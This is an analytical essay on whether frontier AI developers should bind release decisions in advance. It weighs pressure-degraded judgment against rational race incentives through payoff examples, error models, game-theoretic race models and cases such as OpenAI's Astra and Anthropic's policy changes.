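# Why Bind AI Release Decisions in Advance: Degraded Judgment or Race Incentives

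## Binding release rules and two reasons for wanting them

Frontier developers, the companies building the most capable AI models, must decide whether each new model is safe enough to release. Many have written down some of the conditions for release in advance. Anthropic published the first such document in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a 2026 post for the research organisation GovAI. People who want these documents to be binding give two reasons. One is that the people in charge will misjudge the danger when they are under pressure. The other is that they will judge it well enough but release the model anyway because they benefit from doing so.

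Releasing an AI model involves a series of decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, separates research on a model in closed test environments, deployment to the company's own staff, and deployment to outside customers. Before each step, someone decides whether the model can proceed. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. Most of the people who weigh the danger therefore work for the company that would earn money from the release.

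### If-then commitments

Advance rules usually take the form of if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and it delays its work if Y is not ready. The trigger is the test result or capability level that brings the commitment into force. Karnofsky thought the format could appeal to people who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive. People who expect such models next year would get protections by then, while those who think they will never arrive have agreed to little more than running some tests.

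OpenAI's model Astra triggered a commitment of this kind in the summer of 2026. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. OpenAI had committed to halt further development at that point until it had specified matching safeguards and security controls. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal activities with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By 1 September, further tests had convinced OpenAI that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company had delayed parts of the model's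 development and release for several weeks, and that it now considered the new safeguards sufficient for release.

OpenAI had published the first version of this framework in December 2023, long before any of its models came near the threshold. At the time, nobody knew which model would cross it, or what would be lost by delaying that model.

### Fixed rules and discretion

Discretion means leaving the decision to whoever is in charge when it arises. That person weighs the danger against the other concerns of the moment, such as a launch date or a rival's announcement. With a fixed rule, someone has done the weighing earlier, and the person in charge only has to establish whether the trigger has occurred and then do what the rule prescribes. Such a rule is a precommitment, a choice made now that removes later options or makes them less attractive. Published company policies only make options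 less attractive, since a developer can still release a model in breach of its own policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 post about his work at Anthropic, Karnofsky writes that the early hopes for such policies rested on companies working hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had set for themselves, rather than on ironclad commitments.

Real policies mix rules and discretion, and the Astra case has both. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold partly by what it calls "holistic judgment" of the evidence, and it also decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Its written policy for a Critical model was to halt development until it had specified suitable safeguards. In August, the company said it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*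 (2026). The two may amount to the same thing, but OpenAI was the one who decided that. Eleven days after the first notice about Astra, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

A self-imposed rule is one that a developer writes for itself and can amend on its own. A joint rule binds all the relevant developers, by agreement or by law. Some self-imposed rules contain an escape clause, which lets the developer relax the rule, usually because rivals do not follow a similar one. Anthropic's policy had such a clause, as Williams and Freund point out, before February 2026, when the company dropped its commitment to pause.

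Even a binding rule has a drawback. Karnofsky calls rigid commitments a "double-edged sword" because they make it harder to do the wrong thing later if the people who write them foresee the situation well, but harder to do the right thing if they foresee it badly. The later decision-maker also has more information, since the model now exists and the test results are available. Anyone who would rather trust the earlier judgment therefore needs to explain what goes wrong later, and each of the two diagnoses is one such explanation.

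### The two diagnoses

According to the degraded-judgment diagnosis, pressure makes decision-makers underestimate risk, so they release when their calm judgment would be to wait. With the same evidence and the same money at stake, the same people would rate the danger higher on a quiet day. Karnofsky describes a common version of this worry, that vague and flexible policies leave "room for motivated reasoning", and considers it fair as far as it goes. He also reports that risk assessment at Anthropic felt subject to "distortive pressures" as the company tried to prepare for the higher levels of its old policy. Part of that pressure came from the policy itself. Williams and Freund explain that declaring that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it. A fixed rule can move the pressure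 from the release decision to the interpretation of test results.

On the race-incentive diagnosis, decision-makers see the risk correctly but do better for themselves by racing, given what rivals do. Calming everyone down would not change their decision, but changing what a release earns or what the rival is going to do might. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment also makes this point when it warns that voluntary promises will probably not hold companies back in the long run when a great deal of money is within reach.

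"Correctly" needs defining, because often nobody knows the true risk. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Both diagnoses still hold if "correct" means the estimate that the same people would reach from the same evidence without the pressure. People can also misjudge the risk when they are calm, but that is a different problem.

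### Two developers who can wait or release

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Two developers each have a finished model, and each must choose to wait or release without knowing what the other will do. Each release carries a 10% chance of a disaster in which the releaser loses 100, so the expected loss is 0.10 × 100 = 10. A developer that releases alone gains 5 from the customers it wins. A developer that waits while its rival releases loses 12, in customers, staff and influence. If both release, these competitive gains and losses cancel out. The table gives one developer's payoff in each case, and the rival's payoffs follow the same pattern.

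| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer waits | 0 | −12 |
| Developer releases | 5 − 10 = −5 | 0 − 10 = −10 |

If the rival waits, the developer does better by waiting (0 against −5), and if the rival releases, the developer does better by releasing (−10 against −12). This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. Both waiting and both releasing are stable outcomes, because neither side gains by changing course alone, but each side is 10 worse off when both release.

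Suppose the developer thinks the rival will release with probability q. The expected payoff is −12q from waiting and −5(1 − q) − 10q, or −5 − 5q, from releasing. Waiting is better as long as q is below 5/7, about 71%. With these numbers, a developer can think its rival is more likely than not to release and still do best by waiting.

If a developer facing a close deadline and impatient investors comes to see the chance of disaster as 3% instead of 10%, the expected loss looks like 3. Releasing alone then looks worth 5 − 3 = +2, which beats the 0 from waiting. If the rival releases too, releasing looks like −3 and waiting looks like −12. The developer therefore releases whatever it expects the rival to do. But the actual chance of disaster is still 10%, so the developer's real payoff from releasing against a rival that waits is −5. Under less pressure, the same people would have waited and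 taken the 0. Any estimate below 5% is low enough to make releasing alone look better than waiting.

If the perceived risk is again 10% but the gain from releasing alone rises from 5 to 15, releasing alone is worth 15 − 10 = +5, which is again better than waiting. If the rival releases, releasing still yields −10 and waiting −12. Each developer therefore prefers to release whatever the other does, and both end up at −10 when they could have had 0 by waiting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither developer is making a mistake that could be corrected. Assurance that the rival will wait does not help either, because a developer certain of this gains 5 by releasing, more than the 2 it gains by releasing when the rival does.

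In both cases, an outsider sees a developer release a model while its rival holds back. The developer's own explanation may do little to distinguish them. If the developer misjudges the risk as 3%, it sees payoffs of +2 for releasing alone, 0 if both wait, −3 if both release, and −12 for waiting alone, which have the same order as in a prisoner's dilemma. Its managers could sincerely say that they had to release the model regardless of what the rival did, and so could managers with the correct estimate and a gain of 15. The outsider also can't rule out that the risk really was 3% and the developer judged it correctly.

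In more formal treatments, too, the game depends on the size of the risk. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, derives a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is low and a stag hunt when it is higher. The threshold depends on how bad disaster is compared with how good winning is, and the post puts it at 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. Two people who disagree about which game the developers are playing may simply disagree about the risk.

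The race-incentive diagnosis does not need a prisoner's dilemma, though. In the original game, with the risk seen correctly and a gain of only 5, a developer that is sure its rival will release does better by releasing too, whatever the rival's reason. One company's bad judgment can therefore give another company an incentive to race. If the rival releases because it has convinced itself of the 3% figure, a developer that sees the risk correctly still gets −10 by releasing and −12 by holding back, so it releases.

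### Harm from a rival's release

So far in this example, a disaster has hurt only the developer that caused it, which is unrealistic for the disasters that worry people most. Suppose that a disaster at the rival would also cause the developer a loss of 80, or an expected loss of 8 whenever the rival releases. If the rival releases, the developer bears that expected loss whether it waits or releases, so its payoff from waiting falls from −12 to −20 and its payoff from releasing falls from −10 to −18. Releasing is still better by 2. If the rival waits, the developer's payoffs do not change. When both release, each developer now ends up with −18 instead of −10, but neither has any more reason to wait than before.

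*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for RAND, models two countries choosing how fast to develop AI. It assumes that once one country accelerates, both face the full added danger, whatever speed the other picks. The shared danger therefore doesn't affect the other country's choice, as in the model here. But the study's assumption is stronger than the one here, where a second release adds a risk of its own.

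The rival's release limits how much danger one developer can remove by holding back. If the two 10% risks are independent, two releases bring a 19% chance of at least one disaster (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), compared with 10% from one. A developer that waits alone therefore cuts the total risk by 9 percentage points but cannot remove the remaining 10%. OpenAI recognises in its *Preparedness Framework* that a rival's release without comparable safeguards could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". It may lower its own requirements if it rigorously confirms that such a release has happened, announces the change publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival.

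## The view that pressure degrades developers' judgment

In the two-developer example, a developer under pressure read a 10% risk as 3% and released a model it would otherwise have held back. Many people who want release conditions fixed early expect similar misjudgments. Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) argues that because AI systems may keep improving quickly, "a vague promise to improve safety at some unspecified future time isn't enough". Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped shape the idea of responsible scaling policies, wanted developers to name the specific conditions under which they would have to pause, and to plan for a pause while hoping never to need one. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, also asks for specific limits in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), and adds that changes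 to a policy should not happen "in a rushed or opaque way".

Neither post says much about judgment. METR mainly argues that these policies can appeal to people who disagree about the danger, help developers choose which protections to build first, and give the world practice for later regulation. In February 2026, Karnofsky summarised a more relevant worry, about motivated reasoning. He writes that people with this worry expect companies to "do the wrong thing when it comes down to it" and want commitments to be as rigid as possible. Doing the wrong thing could also mean seeing the danger and releasing anyway, so only the part about motivated reasoning concerns judgment.

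Spelled out, the argument for deciding while calm has four premises:

1. People deciding close to a launch will judge worse than they would now.
2. They will not notice that their judgment has become worse.
3. A rule written now will produce better decisions than their impaired judgment.
4. The rule will still hold when it is needed.

### Three ways judgment can go wrong

Pressure could make judgment worse in at least three ways, and not all of them are mistakes about risk.

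The simplest is a lower estimate of the risk, as in the move from 10% to 3%. This is plainly an error about risk, and it is what one would expect if people tend to believe what is in their interest. Karnofsky reports pressure in this direction at Anthropic, to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities and that protections were on track. But he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, so his account is decent evidence that the pressure exists but weak evidence that it lowered anyone's estimate. He was also defending the decision to replace the policy that he blamed for the pressure.

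Pressure can also make people give more weight to immediate gains without changing their estimate of the risk. In the two-developer example, releasing alone brings a gain of 5 and an expected loss of 10. Suppose the gain comes this quarter and the loss, if it comes, arrives later. Someone who gives the near gain two and a half times its usual weight calculates 12.5 − 10 = +2.5 and releases, while still correctly putting the chance of disaster at 10%. Any weight above 2 makes releasing alone look better than waiting, just as any risk estimate below 5% does. The decision is a mistake only by the person's own standards, if they would reject that weighting on a quiet day. Strictly, this effect falls outside the degraded-judgment diagnosis, although a fixed rule could guard against it in the same way. It also differs from the race-incentive diagnosis, in which the gain really is larger and deciding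 on a quiet day would change nothing. Neither METR nor Christiano measures this effect in AI companies, so it remains a plausible guess.

The last possibility is a slow shift in what counts as normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) describes how people come to accept a practice that violates safety norms because they keep doing it and no disaster follows. One of its cases is the Boeing 737 MAX. The plane's MCAS software, which could push the nose down, was at first a minor system for rare situations. Boeing then expanded the software's authority and made it rely on a single sensor, and each change was assessed and found acceptable. In 2018 and 2019, two planes crashed after the software responded to faulty sensor data.

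The evidence for this kind of drift is stronger than for the other two faults. Barkett and colleagues cite a systematic review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, which found consistent evidence of the same dynamics in each industry. They acknowledge that their own cases cannot show how often drift ends in disaster, because they chose well-documented failures. Drift can also build up over years of ordinary work without a deadline, so writing the rule on a quiet day helps only if most of the drift hasn't happened yet.

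Drift is an error about risk when people read too much into a clean record. Barkett and colleagues call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety, which seems slightly too strong. If each release carries a 10% chance of disaster, ten releases will pass without one about 35% of the time, compared with about 90% if the chance is 1%. After ten releases without disaster, someone who initially thought the two risk levels equally likely should therefore put the probability of the lower one at about 72%. The clean record is some evidence of safety, but it is far from conclusive, and the ten earlier models were probably weaker than the one now awaiting release.

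Drift can also change the standard for acceptable risk without changing the estimate of the risk. People see the same danger as before but no longer object to it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) addresses a similar problem when it recommends thresholds as a way to prevent motivated reasoning about what level of risk is acceptable. Some industries already use numerical thresholds. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. The UK's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year. A published threshold makes it hard for a developer to become more tolerant of risk without anyone noticing, but the developer can still meet it by lowering the risk estimate.

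The first premise compares developers' judgment now with their judgment later, and their judgment now may not be very good either. Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, in May 2024 that there had been a lot of commercial pressure ever since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Anthropic published its first policy less than a year after that release, so the company was not writing in an especially calm period. It is also easy to promise a pause years away, because the drawbacks feel remote. People who give too much weight to the near term can release too hastily, but they can also commit to a rule they have not thought through.

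### Whether anyone would notice

If people knew that pressure had taken 7 points off their estimate, they could add them back and would not need a rule. Barkett and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they would know. The people who approved the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* sincerely believed it was safe. The paper contrasts them with the "amoral calculator", who breaks a safety norm after consciously judging that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

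Other people did notice, though. In all three disasters the paper examines (the third is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant), individuals raised concerns and others overruled them, both through the proper channels. Managers at the US aviation regulator overruled their own engineers about the certification of the 737 MAX. The second premise is therefore more plausible for the person making the decision than for the organisation as a whole. Where colleagues can see the problem, giving their objections more weight is an alternative to a fixed rule. Barkett and colleagues propose that staff formally document safety objections, that someone be required to answer them in writing, and that the objections be escalated by a route that bypasses the managers under pressure to ship.

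Karnofsky is an awkward case for the premise, because he noticed the pressure while working under it and could say which way it pushed. But he may not have been able to say how far it had moved anyone's estimate. His view that there had been no unreasonable calls doesn't settle this, because we would expect him to hold it whether his judgment was sound or had slipped without his noticing. A more modest version of the premise seems right, which is that people often know they are under pressure but not how much to correct for it.

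### What later decision-makers know

The main objection to deciding early is that the people who decide later know more. Joseph made this point about Anthropic's policy. In 2024 the company had not yet defined ASL-4, two levels above the models of the time. People had long named capabilities, such as mastering chess, as signs that dangerous AI had arrived, and had been wrong. "The closer you get to that, the more information you have", he said, and the better you can define the tests and the risks. He added that a very precise rule can do harm if it proves wrong, and that a developer loses some credibility by changing it. Karnofsky likewise expected, in his primer for the Carnegie Endowment, that many of the tests and protections of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two.

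How much this matters depends on how large the bias is compared with what people will learn. Suppose that calm people today put the risk from a future model at 20%. By launch, tests will show that the risk is either 15% or 25%, which seem equally likely today. Suppose pressure then lowers developers' estimate 7 points below what the evidence supports. A rule fixed today is based on the 20% estimate, so it is off by 5 points either way. Developers with discretion would estimate 8% or 18%, so they would be off by 7 points either way. If the harm from an error is measured by its square, the harm is 49 under discretion and 25 under the rule, so the rule is better.

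Now suppose the tests will show a risk of either 11% or 29%. The rule is off by 9 points in both cases, a squared error of 81. Discretion gives an estimate of 4% or 22%, which is still 7 points too low, a squared error of 49, so it is now the better choice.

In general, let X be the best estimate that the evidence at launch would support, m today's expectation of X, and b the bias. A developer with discretion uses X − b, while the rule uses m. Whatever is still unknown at launch adds the same amount to both expected squared errors, so the comparison is between b² for discretion and the variance of X for the rule. That variance is the average squared difference between X and m, and it reflects what people learn between now and launch. The rule does better if the standard deviation of X is smaller than the bias.

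The table shows how the costs change under other assumptions.

| | Discretion | Rule, later learning has a standard deviation of 5 | Rule, later learning has a standard deviation of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias of 7 points | 49 | 25 | 81 |
| People correct half of the bias | 12.25 | 25 | 81 |
| Pressure also adds random error with a standard deviation of 6 | 85 | 25 | 81 |
| The calm estimate is itself off by 5 points | 49 | 50 | 106 |
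| The trigger captures three quarters of the variance | 49 | 6.25 | 20.25 |

The case for a rule depends heavily on the second premise. People who can correct even half of their bias do better with discretion than with a rule in both columns. The case also depends on the calm estimate being right on average, since an error of 5 points in that estimate is enough to eliminate the rule's advantage.

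The last row matters most for AI, because an if-then commitment fixes how the answer depends on a test result rather than the answer itself, so it can use some of what people learn later. If the tests capture three quarters of the variance, the loss from following the rule falls to a quarter of what it was, and the rule beats discretion in both columns. Anthropic's first policy had a trigger of this kind for the ability to replicate autonomously. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it crossed the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. That leaves little room for interpretation once the results are in. There is more room during testing, because, as Joseph pointed out, a model will score low if testers don't try hard enough to draw out its abilities. METR was unsure whether anyone could build tests that reliably caught early warning signs without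 constantly raising false alarms. If pressure affects how hard people test, some of the bias comes back, and the figures in the last row are too low.

The time between writing a rule and using it probably also matters. If each year's learning adds 25 to the variance, a rule loses its advantage over a 7-point bias after about two years. OpenAI published the first version of its framework two years and eight months before its August 2026 announcement about Astra, although the 2025 revision shortened the gap. Anthropic tried to keep the gap short from the start. Its 2023 policy defined only the current and next levels of risk, and committed the company to defining each further level before reaching the one below it. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts this approach in *On responsible scaling policies (RSPs)* (2023), his detailed commentary on the policy, but asks for at least a hard upper bound on the level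 after next, even without a final definition, so that any sign of nearing it would cause alarm.

However, people who decide later don't always know much more. Anthropic studied weapons misuse extensively, including through a well-resourced randomised trial, but still had no clear answer more than nine months after switching on its stronger protections. On that question, at least, waiting for better information would not have helped much.

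Squared error is only a rough guide, because an error matters only if it changes the decision to release. Suppose calm people would release any model with a risk below 12%. If the risk turns out to be 15% or 25%, the rule correctly blocks release, while the pressured decision-maker mistakes the 15% risk for 8% and releases that model. If the risk turns out to be 11% or 29%, the pressured decision-maker gets both cases right, and the rule needlessly holds back the 11% model. These results agree with the squared errors. But if the threshold is 10%, the rule is right in all four cases, and the pressured decision-maker is wrong to release the 11% model.

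Squared error also weights overestimates and underestimates equally, although underestimating the chance of a disaster is probably worse. Pressure pushes every estimate down, whereas the rule is too high half the time. If underestimates count five times as much, discretion and the rule nearly tie in the 11%-or-29% case, with totals of 245 and 243.

A developer can also use a rule for some levels of risk and discretion for others. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that many industries set two thresholds. Risk above the upper one is unacceptable. Between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and deciding when it has reached that point takes judgment. The rule then covers the cases where later information is least likely to change the decision.

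### Whether the rule would hold

Joseph was confident in 2024 that Anthropic would keep to its policy. The board had passed it, and he said that he would refuse an order to train a model in breach of it, and that his team would refuse too if he passed the order on. He found it hard to imagine anyone successfully arguing that the company should skip the policy once because a lot of money was at stake.

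This is reassuring about blatant breaches, but if the second premise is true, the main danger is that people will sincerely but mistakenly believe that the model is safe or that the test is faulty. Joseph himself thought it would be legitimate to amend the policy if a test turned out to be far easier than expected and a poor measure of the danger. Some tests will have this flaw, but people under pressure will tend to see it more often than it occurs.

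Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, if a model crossed a threshold before the next level's protections were ready, the company would pause training and analyse the risk. If it concluded that the test had been too conservative, it could design new tests, update the policy and continue. Mowshowitz worried that it could be "far too easy and tempting to dismiss the alarm this way". He also saw that if nobody could cancel an alarm, people would try not to set it off. Anthropic's procedure had the company decide whether the alarm was false while its training was paused, when, according to the first premise, its judgment should not be trusted.

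Christiano thought that requiring publication and board approval would at least ensure that changes to the policy were deliberate, but he would have preferred effective independent oversight. Deliberation helps prevent hasty decisions but does much less to prevent gradual drift, since the board's judgment can drift along with the company's. A developer that writes its own rule can also remove it after long reflection, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

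A rule can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. If later learning has a standard deviation of 5, and the rule holds half the time and pressured discretion takes over otherwise, the average squared error is 37, compared with 49 for discretion alone. This assumes, optimistically, that the rule fails at random. Suppose instead that pressure lowers the estimate by 2 points at half of all launches and by 12 points at the other half, and that the rule holds only under the milder pressure. At the launches with mild pressure, the rule raises the squared error from 4 to 25. At the others, the rule fails and the squared error is 144. The average is 84.5 with the rule and 74 without it, so a rule that holds only under mild pressure is worse here than no rule.

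## The view that racing is a rational response to incentives

In each of those calculations, pressure had pushed someone's estimate away from the evidence. The race-incentive explanation does not depend on such an error, and some people who build frontier models describe their own position much as it would predict.

### Testimony from inside the companies

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They see a real risk that automated AI research could advance capabilities faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. They also write that companies and countries face "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down on their own, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole frontier. The signatories include senior people with influence over releases,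 such as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Leo Gao of OpenAI added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

Pachocki set out his view in an essay, "An Alien Mind", on 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of it in a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*. Pachocki expects AI systems to increasingly drive their own development within a few years, calls for "extreme caution", and worries that no one is prepared. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he also wrote that no developer had solved monitoring and alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

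But Pachocki's position only partly fits the race-incentive diagnosis. He says OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which a company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not do, although he thinks broader interventions are also required. He also writes that an all-out race "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes". That suggests some of the people racing have not internalised how serious the stakes are, which is a problem of judgment.

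The testimony is good evidence that many insiders think the risk is large. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. People with such views do not seem complacent. But the testimony is much weaker evidence about why their companies race, because it is convenient for a company to say that its rivals leave it no choice, whether or not that is true, and signing a statement requires little of the signer. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote on X that tech companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits.

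The money at stake makes the explanation at least plausible. Roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A formal model can help show whether companies that saw the risk clearly would still race, because the modeler can assume that the players have perfect judgment.

### A race in which nobody misjudges the risk

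*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this kind, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level, so the losing teams' precautions make no difference to the danger.

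A team's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to µ, so a higher µ means that skill matters more compared with corner-cutting. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, which is decisive if µ is 0.5 but matters little if µ is 10.

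Suppose that n teams all choose the same safety level s, and that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Each team then wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, or ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain and the cost are equal, which happens at

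s = µ/(en),

or at complete safety if this comes out above 1.

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, both choose s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team wins half the time, and half of its wins avoid disaster, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both took full precautions, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 0.5. Both teams know this, but at full safety either would gain more from a small cut in safety than it would lose, so they end up at a 50% chance of disaster.

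Better judgment would reduce the risk in this model but not eliminate it. Suppose both teams believe that cutting corners is only 80% as dangerous as it is. The same calculation then gives a true chance of disaster of 1/0.8 − µ/(en) = 1.25 − 0.5 = 75%. Correcting the belief lowers the risk by a third, to 50%, and the rest remains however well the teams judge.

### When knowing more raises the danger

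Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge: no team knows any capabilities, even its own, each team knows only its own, or every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give the chance of disaster in each case.

| Teams | Enmity e | Skill range µ | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
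| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is never worse than knowledge in this model, though the last row shows that public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when skill matters little and enmity is low.

In the first row, two ignorant teams take full precautions, because cutting corners is a gamble that usually won't change who wins. Once a team knows its own capability, a weak team can see that its only chance of winning is to skimp on safety. It chooses a safety level of half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of only 0.25. Disasters then happen when both teams are weak.

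If every team knows all the capabilities, the danger comes from close races. Say the leader is ahead by 0.4 and chooses a safety level of 0.7. The other team could win by choosing a level just below 0.3. With enmity at 1, losing is worth 0 to that team, so it prefers a nearly 30% chance of success. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.4. The follower would then have to abandon all precautions just to draw level, which gains it nothing. A leader that is ahead by at least 1 has no reason to choose anything less than complete safety.

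This matters if the proposed remedy is better judgment. The result concerns knowledge of who is ahead. It isn't an argument against accurate risk estimates, because the teams in the model always know the exact risk. In practice, though, the same work often produces both kinds of information. A capability test helps to show how dangerous a model is, and it also shows how the model compares with a rival's. A developer that thinks carefully about its situation may learn that the risk is higher than it thought, and also that it is about level with a competitor.

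This result comes from a model in which each team chooses its safety level only once. No team can see a rival slow down and respond, or catch it cheating. Frontier developers release many models and can study each other's, so the result probably applies best to a final sprint in which one system decides the outcome.

### How much risk it takes to stop a race

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to each other. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents things like the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only while the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks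 at the smaller rate β as its rival's capability advances. Pacing means that both firms advance along the threshold at speed g.

Some numbers from one of the paper's examples make the trade-off concrete: α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate r of 3. Counting time in years, that is an absurdly impatient company, but the logic does not depend on it. Assume for simplicity that the rate of disaster above the threshold is a constant λ. Relative to current profit, pacing together forever is worth

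1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.40,

and racing together forever is worth

1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(2 + λ).

If λ is 0.3, which means roughly a 26% chance of disaster in the first year, racing is worth 0.43. Both firms prefer it to pacing, and permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium of the kind the paper mainly studies, in which firms react only to current capabilities and the state of safety. If λ is 0.9, the chance of disaster in the first year is about 59%, racing is worth 0.34, and both firms would rather pace. Their preference changes at λ = (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.5.

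But racing is still an equilibrium at λ = 0.9 too. When both firms slow down, each gives up some of its own growth but is harmed less by its rival's. A firm that slows down alone doesn't get that benefit, so slowing down against a rival that always races is worthwhile only if λ exceeds (1 − g)α = 1.0. Between 0.5 and 1.0, both racing and pacing are equilibria, much as in the assurance game between the two developers. The loss from slowing down first can be small. In one case that Fudenberg and Koh work out, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up gets 0.340, compared with 0.345 from racing straight away.

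How much better judgment helps therefore depends on the true risk. If λ is 0.9 and both firms believe it is 0.3, they will race. Correcting their estimates makes pacing possible, but they could still race. If the true λ is 1.2, accurate estimates are enough to rule out an equilibrium in which both firms always race. If the true λ is 0.3, racing is best for both firms, and only someone who cares about other people's losses has reason to object.

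Impatience, in the form of a higher discount rate, also favours racing when danger rises as capability moves further ahead of safety. Giving too much weight to this quarter's gains could therefore lead firms to switch from pacing to racing.

The pacing equilibrium also fails if capability is already too far ahead of safety. A pause does not make existing models safe, because they stay above the threshold until safety catches up. If that would take too long, the firms race, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and still leave them exposed to danger. With λ at 0.9 and the numbers above, two evenly matched firms would reject a joint pause that had to last more than about six weeks. More patient firms would accept a longer pause, but however patient the firms are, pacing is harder to start late.

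In Fudenberg and Koh's model, seeing a rival's progress early makes restraint easier, because the threat of a race in response deters cheating. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about information. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm sees its rival's capability only when the rival deploys it, after a fixed delay. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before anyone reacts. Pacing survives delays of up to about seven months when λ is 0.9, but only about one month when λ is 0.6. Since developers deal with each other repeatedly, this model seems the better guide for most of the period in which release rules would operate.

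### More developers, and prizes that nobody should want

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines how the number of competing firms affects the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the chance of catastrophe when AGI arrives is higher.

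There is also a critical number of firms above which their expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit the firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The same reasoning led a developer in the two-developer example to prefer −18 to −20 when its rival's disaster hurt it too.

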